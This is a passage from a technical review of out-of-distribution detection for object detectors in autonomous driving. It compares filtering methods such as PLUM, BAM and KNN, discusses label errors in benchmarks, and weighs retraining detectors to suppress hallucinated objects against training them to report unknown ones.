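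Part of the gap may come from the architecture. A one-stage detector uses the activations at each position both to locate and to classify objects, and these activations may mix an object with its surroundings. The measure may also contribute. FPR95 counts only the unknown objects that a detector reports, so the figures for two detectors cover different objects. If one detector reports 1,000 unknown objects and its filter accepts 300, while another reports 100 and its filter accepts 60, the second filter has twice the FPR95 (60% against 30%), but the second system passes on far fewer false detections. Such differences are plausible, because Redmon and colleagues had found that the original YOLO mistook background for objects less than half as often as Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN. Bensalem's group later traced much of the problem to mislabelled test images.

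### Object-level detection in late 2026

In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) report much lower error rates on BDD100K with PLUM, a method that also leaves the detector unchanged. PLUM averages the features inside an object's rectangle, scales the result to length 1, and measures its distance to the nearest class mean. It then ranks that distance only against those of familiar objects of similar size, and compares objects cut off by the image border only with others at the border.

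The table gives the FPR95 in per cent for Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K. SAFE, another recent method, trains a small extra network on the detector's features.

| Method | Retrains the detector | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | no | 80.77 | 79.04 |
| KNN | no | 42.53 | 39.41 |
| VOS | yes | 45.88 | 37.00 |
| SAFE | no | 23.85 | 13.95 |
| PLUM | no | 24.35 | 13.87 |

PLUM and SAFE are nearly equal on this measure, though PLUM has the higher AUROC on both sets. KNN roughly matches VOS without any retraining, which makes it a natural baseline for BAM too. Bensalem's group later added that comparison. The table omits BAM and methods that query a large vision-language model at runtime.

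Much of PLUM's improvement comes from the layer it uses. Lee and colleagues use the last stage of the backbone, before the layers that only find and classify the known objects. With the same distance and ranking, this stage gave an average FPR95 of 19.1% on BDD100K, compared with 62.0% and 70.2% for the two fully connected layers near the output, the kind that BAM uses. This supports Li and colleagues' explanation, since the layers most specialised for the known classes separated unknown objects worst. It also suggests a way around part of their objection, because the same network has useful information at an earlier stage. Whether box monitors would benefit as much from using that stage is an open question.

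PLUM also weakens the argument about shape. It uses the same simple Gaussian model that VOS uses to create outliers, with a mean for each class and one covariance for all classes, yet it halves the FPR95 of VOS. On this benchmark, the choice of layer and comparison group may matter more than whether the monitor can trace a complicated outline.

The ranking by size addresses uneven false-alarm rates across groups of objects, which an overall figure such as FPR95 does not show. When Lee and colleagues used one cut-off for all objects on BDD100K, some groups had no false alarms while others had a rate of 36.6%. PLUM kept the rate between 2.6% and 5.8% in every group. BAM enlarges its boxes to accept 95% of ID detections overall, so its false alarms could fall mostly on, say, small and distant pedestrians.

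These results still depend on a favourable test, because the familiar and unfamiliar images come from different collections and a method may partly recognise the collection's style instead of the object. Lee and colleagues checked for this by scoring background patches that contained no object. The AUROC stayed within 6 points of chance on BDD100K, which is reassuring, but it reached 73.5% for a detector trained on VOC and tested on OpenImages. They also cite earlier work in which the advantage of VOS largely disappeared when both the familiar and unfamiliar objects came from COCO.

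A 5% false alarm rate is high for a car, even if the false alarms are spread evenly. The BDD100K test contains 206,339 familiar detections in 10,000 images, so a monitor that accepts 95% of them rejects about one per image.

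## Benchmark errors and retraining the detector

On the usual benchmark, even the best filters for YOLO detectors accept about half of the unknown objects that the detectors report. In their 2025 conference paper, He and colleagues trace part of this failure to errors in the benchmark and reduce the rest by retraining the detector. The 2026 journal article by the same five authors extends the retraining to other kinds of detector.

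### Known objects in the "unknown" images

The benchmark, which came with VOS, labels whole images rather than single objects. Its OoD images are supposed to contain nothing from the known classes, so every detection in them counts as a hallucination unless the filter rejects it. If one of these images does show a car and the detector reports it, that counts as an error, so a detector that is better at finding cars gets a worse score.

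Bensalem and colleagues checked the OpenImages test set with a second detector, which recognises more than 500 categories. It found 220 known objects in 104 of the 1,852 images. By their count, these objects made up 12.75% of all detections for the VOC task and 13.77% for BDD100K. They then computed FPR95 with and without the mislabelled images, and found that including them had raised it by 9.85 percentage points on VOC and 5.58 on BDD100K.

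A rough calculation gives the size of effect to expect. Suppose that a share p of the detections are really familiar objects, and that the filter accepts 95% of these and a share F of the true unknowns. The measured rate is then 0.95p + (1 − p)F, which exceeds F by

p(0.95 − F)

With p = 13.77% and F = 50%, the excess is 6.2 points, close to the BDD100K figure. The same F gives 5.7 points for VOC, well short of 9.85. Removing a whole image also removes any other detections in it, which may explain the gap.

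Bensalem and his colleagues also state a lemma that if the detector finds each known object with probability α, an OoD image with n known objects adds αn expected errors. This leaves out the filter. A detection counts as an error only if the filter accepts it, so the expected number is αβn, where β is the share of known objects that the filter accepts. The correction is small when β is 0.95. For example, with four cars and α = 0.8, the image adds 3.04 expected errors instead of 3.2.

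All these counts are estimates, because the second detector makes mistakes too. It is also odd that the same figure of 220 objects is given for both tasks, since VOC's classes include cats and dining tables and BDD100K's do not. But Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found the same fault when they inspected the benchmark's OoD images by hand for *FindMeIfYouCan*. They counted 106 images that showed people or parts of people and 142 that showed dining tables. In many of the table images, the original labels covered only the cutlery, glasses or food.

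Image classification has the same problem. *In or Out?* (2023) examined 400 random images from each of the common OoD test sets for ImageNet classifiers and found that more than half of the images in two of the sets showed a known class. The object detection benchmark is much cleaner and remains in use. Lee and colleagues cited the audit by Bensalem's group but still compared PLUM with other methods on the standard benchmark in November 2026.

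### Unknown objects in the familiar images

The opposite fault loosens the filter's cut-off. Some of the ID images that testers use to set the cut-off contain unlabelled objects from outside the known classes, such as penguins and camels. If the detector reports a camel as a horse, the tester counts the camel as a familiar object, and the filter has to accept more strange-looking detections to reach the required 95%.

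Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 detections in the ID images include 40 unknown objects, which the filter ranks as the least familiar. The cut-off is set to accept 95% of all detections, so the filter rejects 50. These are the 40 unknown objects and only 10 of the 960 familiar ones, so the filter accepts about 99% of the familiar objects instead of 95%. With this looser cut-off, it also accepts more of the unknown objects in the OoD images.

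He and his colleagues again used a pre-trained detector to estimate how common the fault is. The detector found unknown objects in 1,652 of BDD100K's 10,000 test images and in 430 of VOC's 4,952. These objects made up about 4% of everything it detected in BDD100K and 6% in VOC. If the tested detector reported all of them and the filter scored them all as out-of-distribution, they would use up most or all of the 5% that the filter may reject. The real effect must be smaller, because detectors ignore many unknown objects. They considered it impractical to relabel nearly 200,000 BDD100K predictions, so their figures don't show how far the fault shifts FPR95.

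Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, used the same fault in ImageNet's validation set to build a test of 655 images that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Every combination of classifier and OoD method they tried had an FPR95 of at least 51% on these images. The images are hard cases by construction, since each had already received a wrong ImageNet label.

### New test sets

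To replace the flawed images, He and colleagues built "near-OoD" and "far-OoD" test sets of 1,000 OpenImages photographs each. According to the dataset page *m hood dataset*, the near-OoD images show objects that resemble the known classes, so VOC and BDD100K need separate near-OoD sets. They share one far-OoD set, which contains clearly different objects and some backgrounds with no recognisable object.

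To keep known objects out, a program runs YOLOE, a detector that searches for any categories given in a text prompt. The prompt lists the known classes, and the program discards any image in which YOLOE finds one. An optional human check follows, but known objects that YOLOE misses can still get through.

The new images are still general photographs, while BDD100K consists of road scenes. *Drive-SynOOD-OD*, a benchmark from July 2026, avoids this mismatch by using a generative model to add deer, wild boar, dogs, strollers and scooters to BDD100K images. Familiar and unfamiliar objects then appear in the same street scenes, taken with the same cameras, so a filter can't use the style of the dataset to tell them apart, though it might detect the look of generated objects.

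### Boxes compared with nearest neighbours

Bensalem and colleagues compared seven filters on a YOLOv10 detector trained on VOC, with unknown objects from OpenImages. BAM's boxes performed about as well as KNN, with an FPR95 of 53.1% compared with 53.8%, and softmax confidence was worse at 71.6%. Both BAM and KNN still accepted more than half of the unknown objects.

He and his colleagues partly blame atypical familiar objects, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. The filter often scores these as more unusual than real unknowns, so accepting 95% of familiar objects requires a looser cut-off. Without the atypical objects in the test, FPR95 fell to 44.8% for BAM and 44.7% for KNN.

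Dropping these objects is of questionable fairness, because an odd-looking bird is still a bird, and a filter that rejects it raises a false alarm. On the road, such an object might be a pedestrian in a costume, whom the car must not ignore. The selection method is also questionable, because He and colleagues identified atypical objects by distance, using a technique from the paper that introduced KNN. Removing the familiar objects farthest from the rest tends to help any distance-based filter, and it may favour KNN in particular. He and colleagues recommend reporting results both with and without these objects. The result with them is the better guide to how a filter would behave in use.

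After He and colleagues retrained the detectors, KNN usually did better than BAM, though BAM did better for YOLO on VOC's near-OoD set, with 48.8% against 56.8% (lower is better). The BDD100K scores for Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based RT-DETR can't add to this comparison because all 14 are identical in the two tables, which suggests a copying error.

Boxes were meant to be faster and use less memory than KNN, but He and colleagues report that KNN adds only 0.30 milliseconds and 4 MB of memory. They also report 3,376 predictions per second, or 0.30 milliseconds per prediction, so a frame with 20 detections would take about 6 milliseconds if the filter checked them one at a time. BAM added 9 milliseconds per image on BDD100K, and its boxes would need about 57 MB at four bytes per number. BAM's figures come from a different detector, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no reason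 to choose boxes for speed or memory.

### Retraining on similar objects

A filter acts only on what the detector reports, so He and colleagues also retrain the detector to report fewer unknown objects. They train it on images of objects that resemble the known classes but don't belong to them, and treat everything in those images as background. The group's model page, *M-Hood*, gives deer as an example for a detector trained to recognise horses and cows. The researchers used a large language model to suggest the categories and took about 2,000 images from Caltech 256, a broad collection of photographs centred on single objects.

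The classification loss for retraining is

L = L_train + λ · L_similar

where L_train is the usual loss on the original training images, L_similar is the loss on the new images, and λ sets how much the new images count. With the standard cross-entropy loss, a false detection with confidence p costs −log(1 − p). Reporting a deer as a horse therefore costs 2.30 at a confidence of 0.9 and only 0.11 at a confidence of 0.1. Training lowers the detector's confidence on deer and, if the lesson generalises, on other unfamiliar animals too. VOS and the group's earlier repair of box corners also trained networks on stand-ins for the unfamiliar, but those were artificial feature vectors, whereas these are real photographs.

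The table gives the number of hallucinations that YOLOv10 reported on each test set, counting detections with a confidence of at least 0.25.

| Training data | Test set | Original | Original + KNN | Retrained | Retrained + KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | near-OoD | 946 | 443 | 326 | 134 |
| VOC | far-OoD | 440 | 174 | 131 | 60 |
| BDD100K | near-OoD | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| BDD100K | far-OoD | 666 | 371 | 85 | 47 |

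In the abstract of the journal article, Wu and colleagues credit a 91% reduction on BDD100K to a training method that "operates independently of external OoD detectors", but that figure also depends on the KNN filter. Over both BDD100K test sets, retraining and KNN together cut the total by 91%, from 1,367 to 127. Retraining accounts for most of the reduction, since it cuts the total to 218 (84%) on its own, while KNN alone cuts it to 734 (46%). The abstract of the conference paper, which gives 88%, does say that its figure is for the combined system.

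The test categories don't overlap with those used for retraining, so the detector generalised beyond its examples. Bensalem and his colleagues also varied how similar the examples were to the known classes, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares words and images. When they chose the candidate categories whose names were closest to the known classes, the near-OoD count on BDD100K fell from 770 to 143. With the most distant candidates it fell to 226, a reduction of 71%. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on close examples, which partly answers the objection of Li and colleagues that an extra class for "anything else" misses unknowns unlike its examples.

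The retrained detector is slightly worse on known objects. On BDD100K, its mean average precision (mAP), the standard 0-to-1 measure of how well a detector finds, classifies and locates objects, was 0.256, down from 0.263 for the original detector. The comparison is not exact because the table with the 0.263 figure lists different hallucination counts for the original detector (770 and 574 instead of 701 and 666). Bensalem and his colleagues report the loss as about one percentage point.

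A detector that loses little mAP may still lose more performance in use. mAP is calculated over the whole range of confidence thresholds, so it would barely change if confidence fell equally for every object. But a car that uses a fixed threshold of 0.25 would miss the known objects whose confidence fell below it. Bensalem and his colleagues found that recall, the share of known objects detected, held up on small and heavily hidden objects. They suggest this is because the original detector was already poor at detecting them, with an mAP of 0.028 on small objects and 0.066 on hidden ones.

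The method also works on other detectors. He and colleagues first changed Faster R-CNN's output rule to discard any region that scored highest as background. Retraining then cut its near-OoD hallucination count on BDD100K from 2,576 to 394. RT-DETR's count fell from 3,145 to 967, but on VOC's far-OoD set retraining removed only 39% of its hallucinations. Another test examined whether retraining could repair a known fault. A BDD100K detector had reported over 1,000 "pedestrians" in about 900 horse images, and retraining on 100 other horse images cut that number to roughly 300.

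### The cost of suppression

Whether fewer hallucinations make a car safer depends on what was actually on the road. Bensalem and his colleagues give the example of a car that brakes suddenly for a pedestrian who doesn't exist, and suppressing that detection is plainly an improvement. But when a detector labels a horse on the road as a pedestrian, it still gets the location roughly right, and the car will probably brake. If the retrained detector treats the horse as background, the planning software may receive no warning.

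A filter loses less information than retraining, because it can pass on a rejected detection as an "unknown object" with its position. On BDD100K's near-OoD set, KNN alone rejects 338 of the original detector's 701 false detections, and the car could treat all 338 as possible obstacles. After retraining, the detector makes only 133 detections, and KNN rejects 53 of them. The other 568 are no longer reported at all. Some of them may have been patches of background, but the hallucination count doesn't distinguish those from real obstacles, and it would be zero for a detector that reported nothing.

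FPR95 has the same limitation because it covers only the objects a detector reports. Montoya and colleagues found that a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K reported nothing in 59% of the images in one OoD set. They adapted a range of OoD methods to object detection and used the labelled positions of unknown objects to count how many each method found. On average, the methods correctly flagged about 14% of the unknowns that resembled VOC's classes, and between 3% and 9% of those in the BDD100K test. Most unknown objects therefore go unreported even before any retraining to suppress them.

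Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, retrain the detector in the opposite direction, teaching it to report unusual objects under an extra "OoD" class. To make the training images, they paint such objects into street scenes with an image generator and correct the labels with a second detector. On RoadObstacle, a test set of real objects on roads, their detector found 85.2% of the unknown objects, compared with 25.5% for the same kind of detector trained only on known classes and 2.9% for VOS.

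That approach has drawbacks too. The RoadObstacle result included 471 false reports and 474 correct ones, so about half were wrong. Accuracy on known classes fell by up to 2 points, somewhat more than with suppression, though on different data. The extra class did generalise. When Ilyas and colleagues removed the 20 kinds of painted object that also appeared in the test sets, one detector's scores fell by at most 1.5 points. Reporting unknown objects seems the better goal for a car that must avoid obstacles it can't identify. Suppression suits a system that has another way to detect obstacles, or one in which false detections do more harm than missed objects.

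### The errors that remain

He and colleagues sort the hallucinations that remain after both retraining and KNN into three kinds, using examples from the VOC detector. Some come from classes that look alike, as when the detector reports a white tiger cub as a cat or a narrow bench as a chair. VOC has no class for tigers or benches, and its "cat" and "chair" classes already cover a wide range of shapes, so these objects probably have features close to those of familiar ones. A filter strict enough to reject the tiger cub might also reject unusual cats.

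Misleading backgrounds cause other errors. The detector reports a monkey on green grass as a bird, and an offshore drilling platform as a boat. He and colleagues mapped which parts of an image contributed most to a detection. For many objects mistaken for birds, the surrounding vegetation contributed most. In the retrained detector's maps of familiar objects, the background contributed less, which fits the drop in hallucinations. But these maps are selected examples, and the monkey error shows that the detector still depends partly on the background.

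The remaining errors come from similar shapes. The detector mistakes a plant with the posture of a bird for a bird, and a sculpture of a bear in clothes for a person. Details such as feathers or a face would distinguish them, but the detector seems to give more weight to the outline. Bensalem and his colleagues propose training on finer visual details to correct this, and reducing the influence of the background to correct errors like the one with the monkey.
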